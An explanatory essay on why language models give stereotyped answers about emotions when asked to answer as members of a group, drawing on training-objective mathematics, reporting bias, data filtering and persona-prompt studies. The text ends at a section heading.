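# Why Language Models Give Stereotyped Answers About How People Feel

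## What a language model does when asked how someone feels

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large collection of human writing and produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about feelings for different reasons. A user may want to know how a friend probably took some news, or a researcher may have a model fill in a questionnaire in place of a human respondent. If the question includes little about the person except a gender, age, religion or nationality, the model often gives the answer that people commonly give about that group, which may have little to do with how the particular person feels.

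*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7b, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on the sentence "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The sentence comes from a 1990s survey in which students around the world described emotional episodes from their own lives. Asked for the main emotion and told to answer as a woman, the model answered sadness, with a short explanation about loss and distance in the relationship. When told to answer as a man, it answered anger, with an explanation about defending oneself. The student who wrote the sentence was a woman, and the survey recorded her emotion as anger.

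So this woman's record fitted the answer for a man better than the answer for a woman. One miss proves very little, since anyone guessing at a stranger's feelings will sometimes be wrong. But this miss follows a familiar pattern. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) again found that models tied anger to men and sadness to women. This raises the question of where the answer "sadness" came from, since it did not come from her record.

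### From a prompt to a word

Software first splits the prompt, the text that a user types, into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at roughly 75 English words. The strings "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can be three different tokens. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

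The model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Barolo illustrates this with the words "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The model produces a long answer, including any reasons in it, by repeating this step a few hundred times.

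Most of the prompts in the argument study ended with the word "Emotion:", so the model had to supply a likely next word. Each candidate, such as "sadness", "anger" or "fear", had some probability. Swapping "man" for "woman" a few lines earlier changed those probabilities enough to make a different word the most likely.

During training, the model receives the beginning of a real document and assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the correct token, where "correct" means only that somebody wrote it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "participants" was correct and had a probability of 8%, the penalty is about 2.5; if it had 50%, the penalty is about 0.7.

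The remaining step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt in principle gives the same answer every time. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts beforehand. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens more strongly, values above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance, and a value of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used 0, which makes results easy to reproduce but hides how much more probable the chosen token was than the others. A model that gave sadness 40% and anger 35% would print the same word as a model that gave sadness 98%.

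Some newer models no longer let users change this setting. Barolo notes that GPT-5 replaced it with a control over how much the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models, a request that changes the temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. To measure how strongly such a model favours one emotion, a user can still ask the same question many times and count the answers.

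### Base models and assistants

A model that has gone through only the training described so far is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Barolo shows this by giving the same instruction to two versions of one small model. The base version kept writing as if the instruction were the start of a document, while the other version responded to it. If someone types "What would a woman feel after a serious argument?" into a base model, it might produce an answer, four more questions in the style of a questionnaire, or the opening of a magazine article, because documents containing such a line continue in all of those ways.

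Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on the subject, sorts it into three kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example instructions paired with good responses, and mostly teaches the form of an answer.
- Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers, usually by human raters, and makes the preferred sort of answer more probable.
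- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a program do the scoring, for instance by running a test on code that the model has written.

No program can check whether a stranger is sad, so the training examples and the raters' preferences presumably have the most influence on how a model answers questions about feelings. A rater who has never met the person can only judge whether an answer sounds right. An assistant trained this way still computes probabilities for the next token, but the training has shifted them.

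Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model has to become good at simulating characters to predict text written by and about people. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. Continuing the story plausibly requires some model of what David wants. They argue that post-training then selects one character, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete this account is. But it fits questions about feelings well, because asking how a woman feels after an argument is very similar to asking how a character in a story would feel, and the model was trained on a great many stories.

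### Persona prompts

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, such as "You are a woman". It is the usual way to get a model to stand in for members of a group. Researchers call the task emotion attribution when the model is asked what emotion that person would feel in a given event.

A persona prompt only adds tokens before the question, and the model computes every later probability with those tokens in place. It doesn't change the model's parameters or look anything up. The word "woman" affects the answer through what the model learned in training from text containing that word.

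The wording of a prompt affects the model's answer, as does the group it names. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected persona prompts from 47 earlier papers and found three common ways of assigning the role: addressing the model directly ("You are a…"), asking it to think of such a person, and writing a mock interview in which the interviewee has already stated a gender or race. They also found three ways of signalling the group: a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), a label with its category spelled out ("a person of gender 'female'"), and a name with a title ("Ms. Garcia"). They tested all nine combinations on five models. The interview format and the names produced less stereotyped self-descriptions than the alternatives did. Part of the effect of names may be that a surname is a weaker signal than a label. But the interview format would probably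 make little difference to a labelled prompt if the model were using a fixed set of facts about Hispanic women.

Some persona prompts also come close to requesting a generalisation. The one used in the argument example included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Another template in the same study contained a statement that it was critical to stay true to the "characteristics and attributes" of the role. If the role is "a woman" and no particular woman is specified, those characteristics and attributes can hardly be anything except what people think women in general are like.

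### Four things the answer might match

It is tempting to ask whether "sadness" was the right answer, but there are at least four things it could be right about:

- what this person feels, meaning the state itself, which nobody else can observe directly;
- what this person reports feeling, in a questionnaire or to a friend, which also depends on memory, on how the question is put and on what the person is willing to say;
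- what people write about people like this, in novels, news stories, advice columns, forum posts and jokes;
- what most people believe about people like this, which a researcher can find out by asking them.

People's writing usually reflects their beliefs, but not completely, because they write about what seems worth writing about and can believe many things they seldom write down. An answer that matches what people widely write or believe about a group accurately reflects common opinion, whether or not the group's members feel that way.

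Suppose a 55-year-old woman's youngest child moves out. She feels mostly relief, and says so when her sister asks. Someone who knows only her age and situation prompts a language model to answer as a 55-year-old mother whose last child has just left home, and asks for her main emotion. The model answers "sadness". Much writing about the empty nest is about sadness, and most people would probably guess the same. The answer matches common opinion, but it is wrong about what she feels and what she told her sister.

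Small changes to the story make the four differ in other ways. If she had told her sister that she was sad, because that is what a mother is supposed to say, the answer "sadness" would match her report but not her feeling. If she had really been sad and had said so, "sadness" would have been right on all four counts, and nobody could have told from that output what it depended on. The cases where the four differ are therefore the informative ones for testing a model.

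In the argument case the record contains only the woman's own report, which needs careful reading. According to the University of Geneva's *Research Material* page, the survey's organisers asked students for situations in which they had felt each of seven emotions: joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. The woman therefore started from the word "anger" and searched her memory for an occasion, whereas the model was given the occasion and had to name the emotion. A serious argument with someone dear can easily produce both anger and sadness, and she might have told much the same story under "sadness". Her report establishes that she remembered the argument as a time when she was angry, but not that anger was the larger part of what she felt.

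In *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions* (2000), Plant, Hyde and colleagues asked participants about 19 emotions. Participants thought that women experience and express most of them, including sadness and fear, more often than men do. The exceptions included anger and pride, which they associated with men. Llama-2-7b's two answers fit this pattern.

### What "stereotype" means

A stereotype here means a widely shared generalisation about a group. It may be true, exaggerated or false, and flattering, insulting or neither. People often use the word only for false generalisations, as do some psychologists. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, objects that researchers have counted almost any belief about almost any group as a stereotype, and that such beliefs cannot all be false because two groups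 either differ in some respect or they do not. The essay takes one side in a long dispute about how accurate stereotypes are in general, but this point does not depend on which side is right.

The neutral definition of a stereotype is useful for beliefs about emotion. Fischer, Mosquera and colleagues (2004), in *Gender and Culture Differences in Emotion*, analysed reports from 37 countries and found that, overall, women reported more sadness and fear and men reported more anger. If a stereotype had to be false, we couldn't call "women are sad, men are angry" a stereotype until someone had settled how far it holds, and for which women and men.

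A generalisation can also lead to a wrong answer about a person even when it is true of the group. Schneider's textbook *The Psychology of Stereotyping* describes a hypothetical woman, Janice, who knows that most gay men are not effeminate but assumes that a gay man she meets is. Her belief about the group is correct, but she misapplies it. Someone can also apply a true generalisation sensibly and still be wrong, because the person is an exception. If most women did report sadness after such an argument, "sadness" would be the best single guess for a woman we knew nothing else about, but it would still be wrong about the student who remembered being angry.

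### What the model has to go on

Whatever the guess is worth, the model makes it from two things: the tokens in front of it, and the parameters that training has left it with. Barolo writes that the prompt "defines everything the model can 'see'" while it produces an answer. In the argument case that was a gender, one sentence about an event and an instruction to name an emotion. The student's face, her history with the other person and the subject of the quarrel were all missing. (The survey is public, so her sentence may have been somewhere in Llama 2's training data. If it was, the output did not reflect it.)

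Current assistants can take images, files and whole conversations as input, but these help only to the extent that they contain information about the person. Many current models also generate reasoning before the visible answer. This reasoning, which also consists of tokens, can make better use of the details in the prompt, but it cannot supply missing ones. A friend who heard only that a woman had quarrelled with someone dear to her would probably ask what the quarrel was about before saying how she felt. An assistant can ask that too, unless the prompt allows only a single emotion as the answer, as most of the prompts in the argument study did.

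## Why training on text teaches what is said rather than what is felt

Next-token prediction scores a model only on how well it predicts what people wrote, so their feelings affect training only to the extent that they changed the writing. Some simple mathematics shows which answers this training favours and how far those answers can be from what people feel.

### What the training objective favours

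The penalty for each token in the training text is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty, called the cross-entropy, as small as possible.

Take a simplified case with invented numbers. Suppose the words "After the argument she felt" occur many times in the training text, and the next word is "sad" in 70% of cases and "angry" in the other 30%. If a model gives "sad" the probability q and "angry" the rest, its average penalty after those words is

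−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which equals zero at q = 0.7, where the average penalty is about 0.61. A model that gave "sad" 50% would have an average penalty of 0.69. One that gave it 90% would have an average penalty of 0.76, because of the large penalty each time the word was "angry". The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text.

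The same holds for any number of possible tokens. Write p(x) for the share of training texts in which token x follows a given context, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. The cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text. It doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q(x) = p(x) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution matches the distribution of text given the preceding text.

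Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use this result to argue that base models imitate human speakers better than assistants do. They reason that with enough data and training, a base model approaches the distribution of its training text, and that if this text is representative, the model also approaches the distribution of what people write in general. Even if both steps hold, the conclusion is only about what people write, and it would take a further argument to extend it to what people feel.

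Real models only approximate the minimum. Most contexts longer than a few words occur once or never, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. (Some researchers also argue that cross-entropy training itself narrows a model's answers, as discussed in a later section.) But the approximation seems fairly good on ordinary conversation. When Kang and colleagues gave base models the beginning of a dialogue, the models assigned about the same probability to the real human reply as to their own replies, as one would expect if both came from nearly the same distribution.

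### From a feeling to a text

So the question becomes what determines the text. Among texts that mention a group, the share in which a member feels lonely, say, depends on:

- how many members are lonely;
- how likely the lonely ones are to write about it, compared with how likely the others are to write that they are not lonely;
- how likely each of them is to name the group when they do;
- how much outsiders write about the group's feelings, and what they write.

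How often text links a group to a feeling depends on how many members have the feeling, how many of them write about it, and whether they name the group when they do. Only the first is a fact about how people feel. Naming the group matters because a persona prompt names it too. If a lonely widower writes a long post about his evenings without mentioning that he is a widower, the post does little to change what a model predicts after the words "As a widower, I feel".

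Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A group has 1,000 members, of whom 300 are lonely. For every 1,000 lonely members, 50 write about their loneliness, and a fifth of those mention the group, perhaps because they think it explains why they are lonely. That makes 10 texts per 1,000. The other members have less reason to write. For every 1,000 of them, 10 write that they have all the company they want, and a tenth of those mention the group, which makes 1 text per 1,000. The group's own members therefore produce:

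- 300 × 10/1,000 = 3 texts about being lonely;
- 700 × 1/1,000 = 0.7 texts about not being lonely.

Suppose a group has a million members, 30% of whom are lonely, and the members write 3,000 texts that describe loneliness and 700 that don't. Loneliness then appears in 81% of the members' own texts. Suppose also that outsiders, such as journalists, charities, novelists and worried relatives, write 6,000 texts about the group, and 90% of these describe the members as lonely. In total, 8,400 of the 9,700 texts, or 87%, describe loneliness, although only 30% of the members are lonely.

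Every member who wrote in this example told the truth, so the gap between 30% and 81% comes entirely from who wrote and who named the group. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.39, when a model gives "lonely" a probability of 87%. A model that gave "lonely" the true figure of 30% would have an average penalty of 1.09, and training would push that probability towards 87%.

The share in the text is also a poor guide to how common the feeling is. If only 100 of the 1,000 members were lonely and everyone kept the same writing habits, the final share would be 81%. If 600 were lonely, six times as many, it would be 92%, only 11 percentage points higher.

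Other writing habits would cause different errors. If loneliness were shameful in this group, lonely members might write about it at a rate of 1 per 1,000, while the others wrote about their busy social lives at 10 per 1,000. Only 4% of the members' own texts would then describe loneliness. A model also learns from documents rather than from people, so someone who writes fifty posts about being lonely has fifty times the influence of someone who writes one.

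Training text also includes survey results. If a newspaper reports that 30% of a group is lonely, a model can learn to repeat that figure when asked for it, and may use some of that information in answering other questions. But it learns to continue "As a member of this group, I feel" mainly from texts that contain such words, and most of those are not survey reports.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. The term dates from 2013, when Gordon and Van Durme questioned a common assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. Researchers who extracted general knowledge from text tended to assume that the more often people wrote something, the more typical it was of the world.

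Gordon and Van Durme compared how often people write about things with how often those things happen, using word counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Per mile travelled in the United States, a motorcycle was roughly 650 times as likely to crash as an aeroplane, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as about motorcycle crashes.

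They give two reasons. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation give as much information as necessary and no more. Speakers leave out whatever listeners can assume, so hardly anyone writes about "the man with two legs". The second is that people write about what interests them and their readers, so unusual things get a disproportionate share of attention. Common things can still be mentioned more often overall. For example, "brown hair" appeared more often than "red hair", but only by about three to two, far less than the actual ratio of brown-haired to red-haired people.

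Both reasons plausibly apply to feelings. Someone who spends an ordinary evening alone and feels fine has little to report. Gordon and Van Durme add that the bias varies by genre, since sports pages over-report sport. By the same logic, advice columns probably over-report unhappy marriages, because people in happy ones seldom ask for advice.

A model could in principle correct for some of this. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models they tested were better than text counts at estimating how plausible common but unmentioned things are. But the models also overestimated very rare things, which amplified the bias from the training text.

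Colour is a convenient test because people agree on the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with word counts and with the predictions of models such as GPT-2. In a large collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", presumably because writers mention the colour only when it is unexpected. The models' predictions followed the text more closely than they followed the human ratings.

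But those models were small, and Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models up to several hundred times as large. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model, given five worked examples, was right 82% of the time. As the GPT-3 models grew, their predictions became steadily more similar to the human ratings, while their similarity to the word counts levelled off.

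This is good evidence that a large model does more than count neighbouring words. It is also what we should expect from the cross-entropy result. Liu and colleagues prompted the models with "It is known that most bananas have the color". People nearly always finish such a sentence with "yellow", however often they write "green banana" elsewhere, so a model closer to the minimum cross-entropy should answer "yellow" too.

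The colour test doesn't show that larger models will also get people's feelings right. Its human ratings are beliefs about objects, so the larger models moved towards common opinion. Common opinion is correct for bananas because nearly everyone has seen one. But people finish a sentence that begins "Most widowers feel" with what they believe about widowers, and most of them have met only a few.

Indirect clues have the same weakness. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people reveal unstated knowledge when an expectation fails. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "She lived alone, but she wasn't lonely" implies that the writer expects readers to assume people who live alone are lonely, but it doesn't show how many of them are. A model that picks up such hints well will get better at predicting the stereotype.

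People also have this problem when they have to rely on words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) makes this comparison, citing research on blind people whose beliefs about the colours of animals fit the patchy information in sighted people's speech.

More text of the same kind may not help if everyone leaves out the same things. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. People rarely write captions like "a cat to the left of a dog". By the paper's estimate, only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of two billion described a spatial relation. The models did badly at spatial questions, and adding more data, larger models or captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. Telling caption writers to include the missing information, and then training on their captions,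 did help. For feelings, the equivalent would be to ask people who would never have written anything, which is roughly what a survey does.

### Who writes web text, and what filters remove

How much outsiders matter depends on who produces the text. Most training text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from this archive by format and, separately, by topic.

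Wettig and colleagues also checked how two widely used quality filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score highly for educational value. The DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Their figures below are percentages of the text.

| Kind of text | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
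| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays, memoirs and similar nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Personal "About" pages | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Topic: family, friends and relationships | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Blogs and comments make up almost a third of the unfiltered text, so it includes a good deal of writing in people's own voices. But plenty of that writing is about recipes or football, and bloggers can also write about groups they don't belong to. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of text about family, friends and relationships, where one would expect to find ordinary feelings, by nearly three quarters, while the DCLM filter leaves it almost unchanged. Companies often don't disclose which filters they use,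 so outsiders can't tell which column is closer to the training text of a given commercial model.

There is much less evidence on how often writers state who they are. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. The researchers found a social role, such as "photographer" or "mother", on 77.7% of individuals' pages. They did not try to extract race or gender, partly because people state these less often on such pages. People presumably state them even less often in ordinary blog posts, where they are not introducing themselves.

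A low rate of naming one's group distorts how the group's feelings appear in text only if members with one feeling name the group more often than members with another, as in the loneliness example. This difference seems likely wherever people think their group membership explains the feeling, but neither Lucy and colleagues nor Wettig and colleagues measured it.

Most of the websites whose country Lucy and colleagues could identify were American or British. English text about Mongolians, for example, is therefore probably written mostly by people who are not Mongolian, and a model's answer to a prompt that mentions Mongolians will draw heavily on what outsiders wrote.

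Lucy and colleagues also ran ten common filters on these sites, some for quality and some for detecting English. The filters favoured individuals' pages over the polished prose of organisations, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One widely used set of rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. But filters can still remove more pages by particular kinds of people. When a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it discarded about a fifth of those from sites whose creators called themselves "momma" or "mama".

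Filters against offensive content remove text about some groups more than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences flagged by at least one of four such filters. A blocklist of sexual words, used to clean several training collections, accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs accounted for a larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, but the gap was smaller. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

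Writers can also reveal their group through dialect, without naming it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training datasets, so dialect is a weak signal too.

To see what filtering could do to the loneliness example, suppose a filter removed half of the members' own texts and none of the outsiders'. The share of texts describing loneliness would barely move, from 87% to 88%. But outsiders would now have written 76% of the text about the group's loneliness, up from 62%. (How text by members differs from text by outsiders is the subject of the next section.)

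### Models of the writer

There is a serious case that a language model does more than reproduce the proportions in its training text. To predict how an angry letter continues, it helps to represent that the writer is angry. A model trained to predict well might therefore learn about states of mind, even though it only ever receives text.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defends a version of this view and illustrates it with a toy experiment. Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles, each listing ten statements that its imaginary author believes. There are three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas then trained a small language model on the articles without labelling the authors. After five statements of a new article, a simple test on the model's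 internal numbers could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting those numbers to the average for type A made the model produce type A statements 89% of the time.

Andreas describes a similar result from an earlier experiment with real text. Researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units came to predict whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly. Andreas cautions that such experiments show only narrow slices of beliefs and intentions that are useful for specific tasks.

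It would be hard to explain these results if models only stored word frequencies. They are also compatible with the cross-entropy result, and Kang and colleagues write down the connection. If z stands for the writer's state (emotions, beliefs, goals), c for the context and u for what comes next, then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

A good prediction averages what a writer would write next in each possible state, weighted by p(z | c), the probability of state z given the context c. The experiments Andreas describes show that models can do something like this. How much it helps with a particular person depends on how much the context reveals about that person's state.

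In the toy encyclopedia, the model can infer almost everything about the author from five statements. Before the first statement, it can only give each type a probability of one in three. A product review that begins "Broke after two days" reveals the reviewer's attitude at once. A prompt such as "You are a woman" leaves the model much closer to having no text at all. Kang and colleagues write that a short list of traits like this "massively underspecifies an individual".

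A further problem is that p(z | c) describes the people in texts with that context, not the group's members, so every factor that separates feelings from texts affects it. In the invented group, 87% of the texts describe loneliness. Suppose the prompt adds that three friends came to dinner on Sunday, and that texts about members who are not lonely are 20 times as likely to include such a detail as texts about lonely members. The odds of "lonely" then fall from about 6.5 to 1 to about 0.32 to 1, a probability of 24%. Someone who started from the true figure of 30% would have arrived at 2%.

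The detail helps a great deal, but much of the original error remains. A second, equally informative detail would bring the 24% down to under 2%, and the starting point would then hardly matter. With only a group label, there are no such details to correct the starting point, so the answer is the same as the starting point.

When an outsider writes about someone, modelling the writer's mind does not bring a language model closer to what that person feels. Andreas's claim covers people mentioned in a text as well as its author, but a model can learn about a widow from a newspaper column only through the columnist's account of her. To predict the column well, the model needs to represent what the columnist thinks widows feel. If the columnist has never asked a widow, the model gets better at representing common opinion as it gets better at representing the columnist.

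## Text about a group and text by its members

A model that has learned about widows mostly from newspaper columns should sound like a columnist imagining a widow when it is told to answer as one. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this kind of prediction on 16 groups. They had members of each group answer questions as themselves and outsiders answer as if they were members, then measured which set the models' answers were closer to.

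### Why a model might sound like an outsider

The prediction rests on four premises:

1. Authors seldom state their identity, so most text by a group's members reaches the model without a label.
2. When a text does name an identity, an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written it.
3. A prompt that names a group steers the model towards text that names the group.
4. Members and outsiders write different things about the group.

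If all four are true, a model told to answer as a member should sound more like an outsider's imitation than like a member.

The safest of these claims is that authors seldom identify themselves. In an earlier workshop paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (2024), the same researchers allow two exceptions: autobiographical writing and texts signed with a name that suggests the author's race or gender.

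The claim about who writes the text that names a group is less certain, because Wang and colleagues did not measure it and the share written by outsiders must vary between groups. Their example is autism, which outsiders have historically described as a medical condition more often than autistic people have described their own lives. Mothers, however, write a lot that begins "as a mother". Wang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. This can happen because members see their identity as the norm and rarely mention it, as many White Americans do with race, or because other people discuss the group so much, as with non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

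The third premise is plausible but probably incomplete. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia and used it to show that a model can infer an author's type without any label. For example, a model might learn something about blind people from a post that mentions a screen reader, even if the writer never uses the word "blind".

### Members, outsiders and four models

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each identity, 100 members and 100 outsiders answered. The identities were:

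- Black, White and Asian people;
- women, men and non-binary people;
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men;
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and members of Generation Z;
- people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities.

The outsiders imitated groups they did not belong to. Those who imitated White people were mostly Black, Asian or Hispanic, and those who imitated non-binary people were about half women and half men.

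The four models were Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, both small, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In July and August 2023 each of them produced 100 answers per identity to the same questions, after the instruction to speak "from the perspective of" such a person living in America. Everyone answered in free text, and there were nine questions for four purposes:

- One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today.
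- Two asked for political opinions, on topics such as immigration or health care. For each kind of identity, the researchers chose the two topics on which a 2022 national survey linked opinion most closely to that identity.
- Three were annotation tasks, in which people label or rewrite text. The racial groups judged whether messages were offensive, and the gender groups rewrote complaints in a positive way.
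- Three tested how wide a range of ideas a prompt could produce, for example about the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. These involved no comparison with human answers.

Before comparing answers, the researchers deleted words that revealed the identity, such as "woman". They then measured similarity in six ways. Two measures counted shared words and word pairs, and two used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each method, one measure averaged over all pairs of answers, and the other compared each model answer only with the closest human answer. The last two measures placed every answer on a five-point scale, such as conservative to liberal, and compared the distributions and the averages.

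Wang and colleagues tested four models with six measures, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about living with it. In 23 of the 24 comparisons for the White persona, the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what White people wrote about themselves. The same was true in 18 comparisons for the person with impaired vision and 16 for the non-binary person. They single out only these three of the 16 identities on this question.

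The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. Models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 of them for the non-binary persona, 27 each for the person with impaired vision and the member of Generation Z, and 26 for the woman, but only 15 for the White persona. The annotation tasks showed no such effect, because neither people's nor models' answers varied much with identity.

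GPT-4's answer about immigration, writing as a person with impaired vision, is an example of what the measures picked up. The question mentioned legal status, border security and family migration. GPT-4 wrote that it might perceive such issues differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", and that its views came more from sounds, words and feelings that others had described.

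Answering the question doesn't require sight. A blind person can follow the debate by radio, screen reader or conversation, and most sighted people have never seen the border either. A sighted person imagining blindness probably starts with what they would lose, and so thinks first of the pictures they couldn't see. But people who have had poor eyesight for years presumably formed their opinions on immigration the way everyone else does, from politics, work, family and friends. The persona also covered colour blindness, and colour-blind people can see a photograph of a crowd.

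The instruction to speak from the perspective of a person with impaired vision is partly responsible for the stereotyped answers, because it suggests that the impairment should matter. But a person who has impaired vision could ignore that suggestion.

### How much weight the counts can bear

The six measures all use the same answers from each model, so the 24 comparisons are not independent, and 23 out of 24 is closer to four models agreeing than to 23 separate confirmations. A model's answers could also be closer to the outsiders' answers and still be far from those of both groups.

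The fourth premise, that members and outsiders write different things, has a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tested it on their human answers and in many cases found no significant difference. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, but these are not among the groups for which the models most resembled outsiders. The researchers acknowledge that where members and outsiders write nearly the same things, it may matter little in practice that the models are slightly closer to the outsiders.

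Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers to the question about living with an identity and estimated how many came from a language model:

| Identity | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |

These answers stayed in the data because no automatic rule could identify them reliably. Even at eight in a hundred, they could affect the results, because two of the six measures use only the closest human answer, and the human answer closest to a chatbot's may well be one that a chatbot wrote. This would make the models look more like outsiders for women and non-binary people, and more like members for men and Millennials. It could therefore explain part of the result for non-binary people. Nobody made such an estimate for White people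 or people with impaired vision, whose results on that question were the strongest.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the argument suggests. For a few groups, the 2023 models' answers resembled those of outsiders more than those of members, and these were mostly groups for which Wang and colleagues had reason to expect this. For most of the 16 groups, the evidence is weak or mixed. None of the questions was about a particular emotion on a particular occasion, though the one about what it is like to be a member comes closest.

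### Variety within a group

The results on variety were much more consistent. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than the group's members did. Wang and colleagues counted how many words and word pairs in each answer were rare in the other answers from the same group, used two measures of how widely the answers spread in meaning, and counted how many of the five points on the scale the answers covered. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduced variety to the training objective, an explanation that a later section examines.

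When answering as non-binary people, for instance, the models often wrote about how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, as if every non-binary person used "they". One participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. An introduction to the subject for outsiders would quite likely begin with pronouns, so the same texts can lead to both a lack of variety and an outsider's viewpoint.

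Raising the temperature did not remedy this. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.4, where it began to produce nonsense. The count of rare words exceeded the human level only at 1.4, presumably because the nonsense contained many rare words. The other three measures stayed below the human level.

Researchers sometimes add identities to a prompt only to get more varied answers. When Wang and colleagues did this, GPT-4 answered as a Black woman with openings such as "Hey girl!" and as a White man with openings such as "Hey buddy". The researchers also tried star signs, personality types, political leanings and short biographies of at least five sentences. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without race, gender, age or disability in the prompt. The biographies usually produced the widest range, partly because some answers repeated details from them.

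### Names in place of labels

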